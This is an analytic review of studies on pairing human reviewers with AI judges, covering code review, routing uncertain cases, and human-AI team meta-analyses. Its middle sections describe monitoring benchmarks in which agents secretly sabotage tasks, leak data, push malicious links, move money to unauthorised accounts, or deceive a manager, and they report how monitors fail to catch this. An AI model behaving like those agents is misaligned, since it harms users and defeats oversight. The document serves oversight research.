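CriticGPT itself wasn't suitable for practical use, according to Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. OpenAI's later reviewer can read the whole project and run code, instead of judging a short answer by itself. The company deliberately accepted somewhat lower recall in exchange for fewer false alarms, because engineers ignore a tool that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues weigh each comment by its expected value:

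value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

If a real bug takes 60 minutes to fix later, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10, then a comment is worth making when it has more than about a 21% chance of being correct.

Inside OpenAI, engineers changed their code after 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. This rate differs from the reviewer's precision because people can ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one. But OpenAI has built into the model some of the filtering that CriticGPT's contractors did by hand, so human filtering can add less. The more important question for a developer is now whether people still catch bugs that the AI misses.

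In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 code changes from 98 open-source projects, each of which had introduced a bug that people later confirmed. Human reviewers had caught the bug before the project accepted the change in half of the cases and missed it in the other half, so human recall is 50% by design. The best AI reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, included the bug among its top five comments in 79.6% of the cases where people had caught it and 64.2% of those where they had missed it. The shares below are calculated from those rates.

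| | AI caught the bug | AI missed the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Humans caught it | 39.8% | 10.2% |
| Humans missed it | 32.1% | 17.9% |

The AI caught 71.9% of the bugs, and its findings combined with those of the human reviewers covered 82.1%. Human reviewers could therefore add about 10 percentage points of recall, much more than the CriticGPT results suggest. However, Yang and colleagues combined two separate sets of findings and didn't observe people working with the AI. People who had read the AI's comments first might have found fewer of the additional bugs, since the developers in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues did not look far beyond the places the AI flagged.

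The additional bugs that people find may also be less serious than average. People were better than the AI reviewers at catching problems that make code hard to maintain, but worse at catching severe bugs and reliability problems. Developers can also try cheaper options, such as a prompt that encouraged the AI to explore more widely, which improved its bug detection by up to 5.8% and raised its cost by only 10%. Human knowledge may help more in large private projects, where the AI reviewers' performance fell by up to 25.5%, partly because more of the bugs required understanding the project.

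AI reviewers and people also find different bugs when they search a whole project instead of judging one change. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents old versions of 20 projects and compared their findings with 2,457 bugs that the projects' maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. No agent found more than 20.8% of those bugs. Most of the agents' other findings were real bugs that the maintainers hadn't fixed. Agents more often reported local mistakes such as wrong arithmetic, while maintainers more often fixed code that failed to handle some kinds of input.

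Running another agent wouldn't easily close this gap, because different models reported similar types of bug. Even among bugs of the same type, separate runs of GPT-5.6 Luna overlapped with each other about six times as much as with the maintainers' fixes. This supports adding people rather than more copies of the same AI. But the maintainers had 18 months and could learn of bugs from their users, so a reviewer with an hour to read the same code would probably find far fewer bugs.

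## The 2026 tests on wider and safety-related tasks

Jain, who led the DeepMind experiments, also directed two larger studies in 2026 that tested whether people could improve on an AI at other kinds of tasks. In the first, Xu and colleagues gained 0.4 percentage points by sending uncertain questions to people. In the second, Shi and colleagues studied safety-related tasks and found many AI errors that people could correct, but no reliable way to identify those errors.

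### Routing on nine kinds of question

Xu and colleagues collected 1,886 questions from nine existing tests, covering long stories, graduate-level science, logic puzzles, facts that people can look up online, and transcripts in which an AI assistant may be deceiving someone. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 20 times, and its most common answer counted as its verdict. Over 420 people recruited through Prolific answered the same questions, with at least three people answering each one. They could search the web and use AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on those entirely. Many of the questions ask for an answer rather than a judgment of someone else's answer, so they test judges only indirectly.

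The researchers left out one set of simple factual questions because the AI was right on 98.3% of them. Unlike the DeepMind researchers, they used 40% of the remaining questions to choose confidence thresholds and measured the results on the other 952.

| Majority verdicts on 952 questions | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 390 | 41.0% |
| Only the AI right | 266 | 27.9% |
| Only the people right | 85 | 8.9% |
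| Both wrong | 211 | 22.2% |

The AI was right on 68.9% of questions and the human majority on 49.9%. The best hybrid reached 69.3%, while an oracle router would have reached 77.8%.

That gain of 0.4 points is four questions. People got 85 questions right that the AI got wrong, but the hybrid sent them only 9 of these. Since the net gain was four, it lost about 5 questions that the AI had right. The AI's average confidence was 0.65 on those 85 questions, 0.77 to 0.81 on the questions it got right, and 0.52 on those that both got wrong. A low threshold therefore tends to send people questions that they also get wrong, and a higher one starts to send them questions that the AI had right. Even the best threshold, chosen using the test questions themselves, would have gained only 0.6 points.

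A net gain of four questions is too small to show that routing helped at all. Xu and colleagues estimated the study's statistical power, its chance of detecting a true gain of 0.4 points, at 5.4%. That is barely above the 5% rate at which such a test reports an effect when there is none. They had planned for a gain like DeepMind's 1.6 points, which they estimated would take 1,500 questions to detect. With about nine corrections and five new errors, the true gain could plausibly be anything from slightly below zero to about 1.2 points. So the study can't rule out a small benefit, but it is fairly good evidence against one as large as DeepMind's across this mixture of tasks.

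Three of the four questions came from FACTS Search, the set that requires looking up facts online. Accuracy there rose from 86.7% to 88.3%, about the same as DeepMind's gain on a similar task. The fourth came from a science set in which the researchers had always left the correct answer first. People picked the first option more often there than in other sets, so that question deserves little weight.

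### Confidence and luck in the deception tasks

In three of the nine sets, the reviewer reads a transcript and decides whether an AI assistant's behaviour is suspicious. The SHADE-Arena transcripts show an agent doing routine work, such as organising emails, and sometimes also carrying out a secret harmful task. In Hidden Agenda, a tutor may try to get the user to click a suspicious link, run code or share an email address. In Web of Lies, an assistant may argue for a false answer.

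These tasks are closer to a judge's real work than the science questions, and people had more to contribute. Only the people were right on 28 of the 184 deception transcripts (15%), compared with 57 of the other 768 questions (7%). Routing gained nothing on any of the three sets. The researchers measured the AI's confidence in 39 ways, including its stated confidence and the agreement among its answers. The best measure had an AUROC of 0.523 on the deception tasks, whereas the best on a broader sample of questions reached 0.81. The low AUROC on the deception tasks was mainly due to SHADE-Arena, where the AI was wrong on about four in ten transcripts but its confidence stayed high.

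Some of those errors may be faults in the labels. A SHADE-Arena transcript is labelled deceptive only if the agent succeeded at its secret task, so an agent that tried to leak data and failed is labelled innocent. A judge that rightly calls that agent's behaviour suspicious is then marked wrong. Shi and colleagues also used SHADE-Arena, and found a transcript in which the AI judge had accurately described a theft of data although the agent was labelled innocent. If such cases are common, the confidence scores look worse than they are.

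The opportunity on these tasks also includes lucky guesses. On SHADE-Arena, the human majority was right on only 42.2% of the yes-or-no questions, yet the opportunity was 21.9%, the largest of any set. The AI was wrong on 42.2% of the transcripts, and random guessing would be right on half of those, which gives an opportunity of 21.1%. An oracle router gets credit for every such guess because it picks the human answer whenever the human is right and the AI is wrong. A large opportunity on yes-or-no questions is therefore weak evidence that people noticed something the AI had missed.

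### Two candidate answers, or many small questions

Xu and colleagues also tested two kinds of assistance on 122 questions where the AI's confidence was lowest. In the first, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. In the second, the AI split the question into subtasks and answered those it was confident about. People answered the remaining subtasks, about a fifth of the total, and the AI combined all the results into a final answer.

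| Individual accuracy | Alone | Two candidate answers | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | 35.8% |
| AI wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | 20.5% |

Candidate answers raised people's overall accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. Most of the improvement came on questions the AI answered correctly, where a developer doesn't need a person. The smaller rise on the other questions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). People adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

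Xu's team attributes this to how much work it takes to check an answer. Someone with a long story to read can use a candidate answer to find the relevant passage and then quickly confirm it. On a tedious logic puzzle, checking a suggested answer takes as much work as solving the puzzle, so people are tempted to accept the suggestion. The second candidate didn't help much either, because people tended to settle on the first and discount the second, even when it was correct.

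Subtasks worked best on questions made of separate facts, such as which politician took office in the year of two other events. On the deception tasks, the method gave the wrong answer on all 17 transcripts. In one, an assistant tried to get the user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The AI divided the task into ten subtasks about weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. The AI wrote 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and payments, and answered them all itself. No subtask in either case involved checking whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously, so a person could have completed every one correctly without exposing the deception.

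### Safety-related tasks with evenly matched judges

For the October study, Shi and colleagues reviewed more than forty existing tests and kept 3,957 items from eight datasets. Some items concern whether a household robot should carry out a plan, whether an AI's message is deceptive, or which of two replies a user preferred. Others cover cultural knowledge, web searches, reasoning puzzles, and cases where law or medicine calls for treating groups of people differently.

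The 416 reviewers, again from Prolific, gave 35,613 judgements, three per item in each of three conditions: working alone and with each of two kinds of AI assistance. The most common of the three answers became the panel's verdict. The main AI was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the researchers repeated most comparisons with Gemini 3 Flash. Each model answered five times, and its most common answer became its verdict.

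Unassisted panels were right on 62.5% of items and Sonnet on 65.3%. Only the panel was right on 12.7%, and only Sonnet on 15.5%, so an oracle router, which always picks the correct side when there is one, would have reached 78.0%. If the two sides' errors had been independent, only the panel would have been right on about 21.7% of items. The actual share was about 9 points lower because the panel and Sonnet often erred on the same items.

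A developer could also use a second AI instead of the panel, but it would add less new information. The errors of Sonnet and Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people and a model. Sonnet and Gemini were about as alike as the most similar pair of Kohli's nine judges, whose pairwise correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. By the formula for effective votes, the two models count as 1.25 independent votes, and a model with a human panel counts as about 1.4.

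On the 3,163 items that Shi and colleagues reserved for testing, an oracle router would also have been more accurate choosing between Sonnet and the panel (79.1%) than between Sonnet and Gemini (74.9%). The panel was slightly less accurate than Gemini overall, but it corrected more of Sonnet's errors on seven of the eight datasets.

### Where people corrected the AI

The table compares Sonnet with unassisted panels on the test items. The last two columns, opportunity and risk, follow from the published accuracies and oracle scores.

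| Task | Items | AI right | People right | Only people right | Only AI right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 477 | 52% | 50% | 15% | 17% |
| Unsafe agent plans | 511 | 78% | 85% | 10% | 4% |
| Facts | 1,467 | 74% | 73% | 11% | 12% |
| Preferred replies | 412 | 53% | 46% | 17% | 24% |
| Reasoning | 238 | 49% | 40% | 11% | 21% |
| Bias and fairness | 58 | 84% | 38% | 7% | 53% |

People had the clearest advantage on the robot plans, the only group where they would have fixed more AI errors than they introduced. Among plans that spell out the objects and actions involved, people refused 48 unsafe plans that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only 2 that people accepted. People also wrongly refused 15 safe plans that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet wrongly refused 1 that they accepted. Using people instead of Sonnet would have caught 46 more unsafe plans and raised 14 more false alarms,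 a trade-off most developers would gladly accept.

The panel had a smaller advantage over Gemini, which was right on 83.6% of the plans, compared with the panel's 84.7%. Using people instead of Gemini on the same kind of detailed plan would have caught a net 12 more unsafe ones. Switching the AI judge from Sonnet to Gemini would therefore have gained most of what adding people to Sonnet could.

The deception figures are harder to interpret. Most of those items come from Liar's Bench, where Sonnet was right on 46.6% of yes-or-no questions and people on 46.9%, both below the 50% expected from guessing. One group of items, in which an AI agent trades shares and reports to its manager, still showed a clear pattern. Sonnet wrongly flagged 31 honest reports as deceptive that people correctly cleared, while people wrongly flagged only 2 that Sonnet cleared. But Sonnet also caught 4 deceptive reports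 that people missed, and people caught none that Sonnet missed. On these items, people would have improved precision and slightly lowered recall.

Reviewers' disagreements with Sonnet looked most useful when the task was to choose between two replies, but much of the 17% could be luck, because Sonnet was right on only 53% of these choices and the reviewers on 46%. The reference label was the original user's preference, and the reviewers couldn't see the earlier conversation that had shaped it.

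People did far worse than the AI on bias and fairness. The researchers had built these items from legislation and medical sources, and lay reviewers can't be expected to know what those require. The 53% risk is based on only 58 items, but it is large enough that unassisted lay review would clearly have done harm.

The format of the cultural questions happens to help show when human review is useful. Each question lists several possible answers, and the judge marks each one true or false. In 1,141 of the 1,227 questions, exactly one answer is true. When Sonnet marked more than one answer as true and people disagreed with it, people were right 96 times and Sonnet 23 times. When it marked exactly one, people were right in 20 disagreements and Sonnet in 133. Sending people only the questions where Sonnet marked more than one answer as true would have produced a net 73 more correct results, a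 gain of about 6 percentage points. But a developer would need labelled data to discover this rule, and could then try telling the AI that most questions have one true answer instead.

Xu and colleagues also found differences between what people and the AI judged well. On web searches, people corrected the AI on questions that needed a single lookup, while the AI did better when an answer depended on a chain of facts. On deception, people noticed when an assistant steered the conversation towards somebody's email address, and the AI detected suspicious links and code. People also recognised frauds familiar from ordinary life, while the AI was better at detecting a wrong amount in routine work. These patterns are plausible, but some rest on a dozen items or fewer.

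### What assistance did to the corrections

Shi and colleagues revised both kinds of assistance from the earlier study. Sonnet now supplied up to three candidate answers, in random order so that people wouldn't favour the first. Gemini supplied the subtasks and had to explain how each related to the question, to avoid a repeat of the gardening problem.

| Assistance | Panel's overall accuracy | Where that AI was wrong | Where that AI was right |
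|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | up 7.3 points |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | up 11.5 points |

Overall accuracy changed little, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. With candidate answers, the opportunity for people to correct the AI fell from 12.7% to about 7%, so even an oracle router could have reached only about 72% accuracy instead of 78%. Subtasks made the panel 2 points more accurate but less useful alongside Gemini, because people improved on questions whose answers the developer already had.

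People working alone correctly identified 89.7% of detailed unsafe robot plans. This fell to 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks. Accuracy on safe plans rose, so overall accuracy would have hidden much of the decline.

The size of this drop is uncertain, because the researchers ran the conditions as separate studies and can't show that they assigned people at random. Only 11 people gave the unassisted verdicts on robot plans, averaging about 175 each. The 21 people in the candidate-answer group averaged about 90, and the 43 in the subtask group about 45. Reviewers in the DeepMind study improved with practice, so the unassisted group's extra practice may explain part of the drop. The direction is more believable than the exact figures, because people also corrected fewer AI errors across the whole collection, and DeepMind's reviewers had over-relied on AI verdicts too.

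People tended to choose the answer Sonnet ranked first, even though the answers were shown in random order. When Sonnet ranked a wrong answer first but also listed the right one, people who chose a listed answer picked the right one only 11% of the time on Liar's Bench and 16% of the time on the preference task. Both tasks have two possible answers, so random guessing would be right about half the time. People couldn't see the ranking, which suggests that the explanations persuaded them.

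In one case, a trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips and told its manager that it had considered the tips. The reference label was "not deceptive", because the message disclosed the tips. All three people who judged the message without AI help agreed. Three others saw an AI's candidate answer, which claimed that the agent was trying to obscure the real basis for the trade. All three followed it and called the message deceptive, though they were less confident than the first group.

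The subtasks often left people little to do. On the cultural questions, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, and 86.5% of sessions had none left to answer. The method could also mislead people when Gemini was right. One question asked for a Danish film director whose birth year was a certain number of years from those of two other Danes. Gemini's final answer was correct, but people saw only its subtasks. The three people each started from a different pre-filled fact and arrived at a different wrong director.

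Some losses had causes other than misplaced trust. On the web-search questions, candidate answers lowered the panel's accuracy by 26.3 points, partly because the assisting model had no web access. Assistance raised accuracy most on bias and fairness, by more than 30 points, but the panel was still much less accurate than Sonnet alone.

People can also trust a good AI too little. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants tried to detect deception with help from an AI. They reached an AUROC of only 0.76 when the AI's own was 0.90, and 0.57 when the AI's was 0.54. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical might therefore lead them to accept fewer of an AI's wrong judgments but reject more of its correct ones.

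### Why routing captured so little

Shi and colleagues tested routing in 260 configurations, each combining a dataset, a confidence signal, a way of rescaling that signal, and a pairing of people with an AI. Even with the best-performing routing rule for each configuration, the hybrid averaged 0.3 points below the better single judge. They chose each rule using the test results, which favours routing. But the comparison also favours the single judge, because the better one could be the AI on one dataset and people on the next, and a developer wouldn't know in advance which to pick.

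Routing did slightly better than Sonnet alone. One rule compared Sonnet's five answers with the panel's three and took the verdict of whichever set had more internal agreement. It raised accuracy across all test items from 67.0% to 67.9%, more than chance would easily explain. The net gain was 29 items, 18 from the cultural questions and 11 from the web searches. Gains and losses on the other six datasets cancelled out.

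Routing thus worked mainly on checkable facts in all three of Jain's studies. Even on those, using a better AI could improve accuracy more than adding a panel. On the web-search questions, people's help raised Sonnet's accuracy from 81.2% to 85.8%, but Gemini alone reached 89.2%. Adding people to Gemini under the same rule raised its score by one question out of 240.

The confidence scores were somewhat informative, with AUROCs of 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence, 0.68 for Gemini's and 0.64 for agreement within the human panel. However, Sonnet often gave the same wrong answer five times. When this happened on unsafe robot plans, the rule kept Sonnet's verdict even if all three people disagreed, because it settled ties in the AI's favour. Settling ties this way lost 39 corrections with Sonnet and 18 with Gemini. A more elaborate rule used both confidence scores to estimate each side's chance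 of being right, but it chose Gemini every time and missed all 418 available corrections.

Low AI confidence also didn't mean people would do better. When at least two of Sonnet's five answers differed from the rest, people won 33 disagreements and lost 17 on cultural questions, but won 11 and lost 17 on reasoning puzzles.

Relying on people's own confidence is also risky. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised a coding agent whose work sometimes contained defects that caused no visible failure. Participants who missed these defects were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the problem, and others misread the evidence of a defect. Assistance may add to this problem. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, people who worked on subtasks reported higher confidence, so the router chose them more often. Compared with a hybrid that used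 unassisted people, the resulting hybrid was half a point less accurate with individual reviewers and half a point more accurate with panels, so neither difference means much.

Routing is easier when the second judge is better on almost everything. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) describes systems in which a cheap AI judge decides first and sends uncertain cases to Claude Opus. On one test, a system with a strong first judge sent 10% of cases to Opus. It was right 90.7% of the time, compared with 91.7% for Opus alone, and cost 15% as much. With a weak first judge, the system had to send 80% of cases to Opus to get within a percentage point of Opus's accuracy. These systems save money by finding cases where the first judge might be wrong, but a human-AI hybrid also has to predict whether the people will be right.

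### Looking inside the model and sorting by content

A model's internal workings might reveal errors that its answers don't. Shi and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.5-9B, a small model whose internals they could inspect. They used a probe, a simple classifier that uses the numbers a model computes while processing text, to predict whether Qwen's answer was correct. They also fine-tuned small add-ons to the model to make the same prediction. Another probe predicted from the question alone whether Qwen or the people should answer it.

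| Task | Qwen | People | Best trained router | Oracle router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by agents (SHADE-Arena) | 63.8% | 61.0% | 66.7% | 83.8% |
| Deceptive messages (Liar's Bench) | 36.9% | 46.9% | 47.7% | 53.9% |
| Unsafe robot plans | 76.9% | 84.7% | 85.5% | 90.8% |
| Reasoning | 40.3% | 39.9% | 44.1% | 56.7% |
| Bias and fairness | 48.3% | 37.9% | 48.3% | 65.5% |

The table overstates how well the routers work because it shows the best of four for each task, chosen after the results were known. No single method improved results consistently. The gain on SHADE-Arena is three transcripts out of 105. The question-reading probe sent 95.8% of all questions to people, mostly because Qwen was so weak. On the web-search questions, Qwen was right 7.9% of the time and people 80.4%, so the router only had to learn to send every question to people.

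A separate test had slightly more encouraging results for deception. On transcripts from the earlier study, a trained add-on predicted Qwen's errors with an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.62 for counting how often its answers agreed. On SHADE-Arena, Qwen gave five identical answers to 62% of the items, so counting couldn't separate its errors from its correct answers on those items. The add-on reached 0.67 there, but someone who knew whether Qwen's other answers to the same item were correct could have reached 0.90. Qwen's errors on these transcripts were therefore fairly predictable in principle, but the add-on detected only part of the pattern.

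The researchers also tried routing by subject matter. GPT-5.4-mini read each question and followed written rules based on the patterns that Xu and colleagues had found. For example, it sent simple web lookups and signs of social manipulation to people, and technical questions and long documents to the AI. Averaged across the datasets, this routing did 1.1 points worse than the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance. On Liar's Bench it beat the AI by 4.6 points, but sending everything to people would have beaten the routing by 7 points.

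The rules were hard to apply consistently. One told the model to send mechanical procedures to people and formal reasoning to the AI. When the researchers added eight examples to the prompt, the model changed where it sent 20 of 54 logic puzzles, describing the same puzzles as mechanical under one version of the prompt and formal under the other. The rules also assumed that people would search the web, but the researchers don't know how many did.

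Content rules recovered many corrections that agreement among answers had missed, mainly on cultural questions and preferred replies, but they helped much less with safety. Across the robot plans and the two deception datasets, the agreement method and both versions of the content rules all missed the same set of about 59% of available human corrections, compared with only 3% or 4% on the other five datasets.

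### How far these results apply

All the reviewers were lay people. A lawyer could probably do much better on the fairness items, and a security engineer on the agent transcripts. The studies can't show how much better, and experts would cost more.

The 12.7% opportunity would also be too high an estimate for most ordinary work. Shi and colleagues chose datasets on which a trial model scored below 70%, and dropped one test of hidden flaws in code because the model already scored 95.8% on it. If such difficult items made up a tenth of a developer's cases, and the AI were right on all the others, the opportunity would be about 1.3%. The developer would then need a good way to find the difficult tenth before the panel could help much.

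Small choices in handling the data could also reverse the findings. At one stage, the unassisted panel for the web searches had about seven people per question and the assisted panels had three, and the extra votes alone made assistance look harmful. On the cultural questions, the software had discarded 25.8% of unassisted answers because of their format but almost none from the subtask group, which produced most of the apparent benefit of subtasks. The researchers corrected both faults before reporting their results.

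Models stronger than GPT-5-mini, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash are now available. They will make fewer of the errors that people corrected in these studies, but the studies can't show whether people would still notice the errors that remain.

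## What pooled studies of human-AI teams show

Researchers have tested human-AI teams on many tasks outside AI safety, from recognising skin cancer to spotting fake hotel reviews. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 such experiments. On average, the teams did better than people alone but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

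Their meta-analysis, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, combines the results of earlier studies. They searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. An experiment qualified only if it measured the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of the 5,126 papers in the initial search, 74 met the criteria. These papers covered 106 experiments, which gave 370 effects because many tested several arrangements or outcomes.

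### The average effect

The experiments used different measures, such as accuracy, error and quality ratings. To compare them, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (team's average − comparison's average) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much performance typically varies from person to person. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If reviewers' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 would mean the team was 2.3 points less accurate than the comparison.

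On average, human-AI teams performed worse than the better of the two partners working alone, with an effect size of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). They performed better than people working alone, with an effect size of 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74).

The results varied a lot around the average. In 140 of the 315 effects on decision accuracy (44%), the team beat the better partner alone. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore looked for features that distinguished the successes from the failures.

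| Results included | Effects | Team against the better partner (g) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 |
| Human better alone | 121 | +0.46 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 |
| Decisions with two options | 132 | −0.53 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 |

The largest difference depended on whether the person or the AI was better alone. In one of the pooled experiments, people used the same interface for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the team 69%, so adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone. On bird photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026)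 describes a related "dominance trap" in seven clinical case studies, in which a strong AI advantage can make people correct the AI less.

The type of task also mattered. In a decision task, a person chooses from a set of options or gives a number, while a creation task calls for an open response. Judging an output is a decision task, whether the verdict is a yes or no, a score, or a preference between two answers. Inventing a new attack is closer to a creation task. The average effect for creation tasks was positive, but its interval (−0.09 to 0.48) included zero.

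A developer who wants yes-or-no verdicts and whose AI judge is already better than the reviewers therefore faces the conditions in which teams did worst. These groups overlap, so their separate figures can't be added together. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation did not significantly change the average.

### Newer studies with generative AI

The early results seemed to improve over time, from an average of −0.56 for experiments published in 2020 to 0.01 for 2022 and 0.11 for the first half of 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect. A reader could reasonably have expected better AI to make the average positive.

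Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, tested this on experiments with generative AI, almost none of which were in their first analysis. AI agents searched for papers, decided which ones qualified and extracted the numbers. By October 2026 they had collected 1,955 effects from 420 papers. Teams again did better than people alone, with a g of 0.53, but worse than the better partner, with a g of −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18), so the apparent improvement did not continue.

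This second figure comes from only 171 effects in 54 experiments, because most researchers still hadn't measured the AI alone. Without eight outlying experiments, the figure shrinks to −0.20, which is still a loss. The agents may also have made mistakes. A model from another company checked 30 papers and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes, but the researchers' own checks were small.

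### Why the average says little about routing

In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision, so the pooled figure mainly measures assistance. With routing, people may never see the AI's verdict, and even reviewers who are less accurate than the AI overall can improve its results, as they did in the DeepMind experiments.

Only three of the 106 experiments divided the work between people and AI in advance, and only one of those used routing. In that experiment, the AI learned to classify images and to predict how well a person would classify them. It classified the images on which its predicted accuracy was higher than the person's, and people classified the rest. Together they were right on 84% of images, compared with 75% for the AI alone and 67% for people alone. In the second experiment, physical therapists gave the AI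 feedback about particular patients, and the combination scored 93%, compared with 87% for the AI alone. In the third, people who edited AI summaries produced slightly worse summaries than people who wrote their own.

The average effect in these three experiments was 0.22, but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could easily be a loss. The 2026 analysis also links dividing the work to better results relative to the better partner alone (p = 0.031). But Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways. The direct tests of routing by Jain, Xu, Shi and their colleagues are better evidence for a developer than either pooled average.

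The analyses also don't show whether people help prevent rare, serious failures, because most of the pooled experiments used a single measure of performance. Vaccaro and colleagues note that people may be worth including if they prevent a few very serious errors, even when they lower average performance.

### How explanations lead people to accept wrong answers

A person who receives AI advice can lose accuracy by rejecting good advice or accepting bad advice. Explanations might help with both by letting a reviewer check the AI's reasoning. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. To give teams a good chance of success, they selected questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Earlier experiments had often used an AI far more accurate than its human partners. In one, people scored 51%, the AI 87% and the team 75%.

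The study recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: deciding whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. The explanation was a set of highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

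On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%, but people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time. People with AI assistance can therefore be more accurate than either people or the AI alone when the two are about equally accurate. Also showing them an explanation of the AI's answer did not improve accuracy, which was 88%. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because people found the AI's mistakes there easier to spot.

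The researchers also tried explaining the AI's second most likely answer whenever its confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't improve. Doubting a recommendation helps only if the person can then find the right answer. Participants found out after every question whether they had been right, which gave them a chance to learn when to trust the AI. Reviewers of a model's outputs seldom get such feedback.

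*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared explanations with source material as aids for checking claims. Its 80 participants each checked 20 claims, half of them false, that other people had written to be hard to verify. ChatGPT read ten Wikipedia passages about each claim and gave a verdict with a short explanation. It was right on 78% of claims. One group of participants saw only the claim, and the others saw different kinds of help. The last two overall figures are calculated from the other columns.

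| What people saw | Overall accuracy | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | about 77% | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both answers | about 69% | 73% | 56% |

People were almost equally accurate overall with the passages and with the explanation, and they took one minute per claim with the explanation, compared with two and a half with the passages. But a developer adds reviewers to catch the AI's errors, and on the claims ChatGPT got wrong, people were less accurate with the explanation than with no help. Showing people arguments for both answers removed most of this harm, but also much of the benefit when ChatGPT was right. No group was more accurate overall than ChatGPT alone.

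Each group had only 16 people, so the smaller differences are uncertain. The main pattern is more credible because reviewers also over-relied on AI verdicts when checking Gemini's sentences, and corrected fewer AI errors on safety-related tasks with assistance.

Expertise reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, their accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%, and experienced radiologists were also affected. The paper also describes an experiment in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately flawed one. Improving an AI judge may therefore lead its reviewers to catch fewer of the remaining errors.

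### Deciding before seeing the AI's verdict

One proposed remedy is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This should reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer you see. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this alongside two other ways of making people think before accepting advice.

The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the two ordinary designs, participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these designs added a confidence score when the AI was unsure. In the three "cognitive forcing" designs, participants either decided first and could revise after seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or clicked a button to see it. The table shows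 how often people picked the right ingredient to replace. The middle column is calculated from the other two.

| | All meals | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | about 40% | 49% |
| Ordinary designs | 56% | about 72% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | about 67% | 27% |

The forcing designs helped people resist wrong suggestions, but people still did much worse than participants without AI on meals where the AI was wrong. People using these designs also seem to have followed good advice slightly less often, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Both kinds of team scored well below the AI's 75% accuracy on its own.

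Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs and report their results together. Their experiment therefore supports making people think first in general, but they give no separate figure for deciding first. They cite an earlier study in which people made better decisions when they saw the AI's recommendation after their own attempt. According to Bansal and colleagues, similar methods in that study were effective, but the human-AI team still didn't outperform the AI alone.

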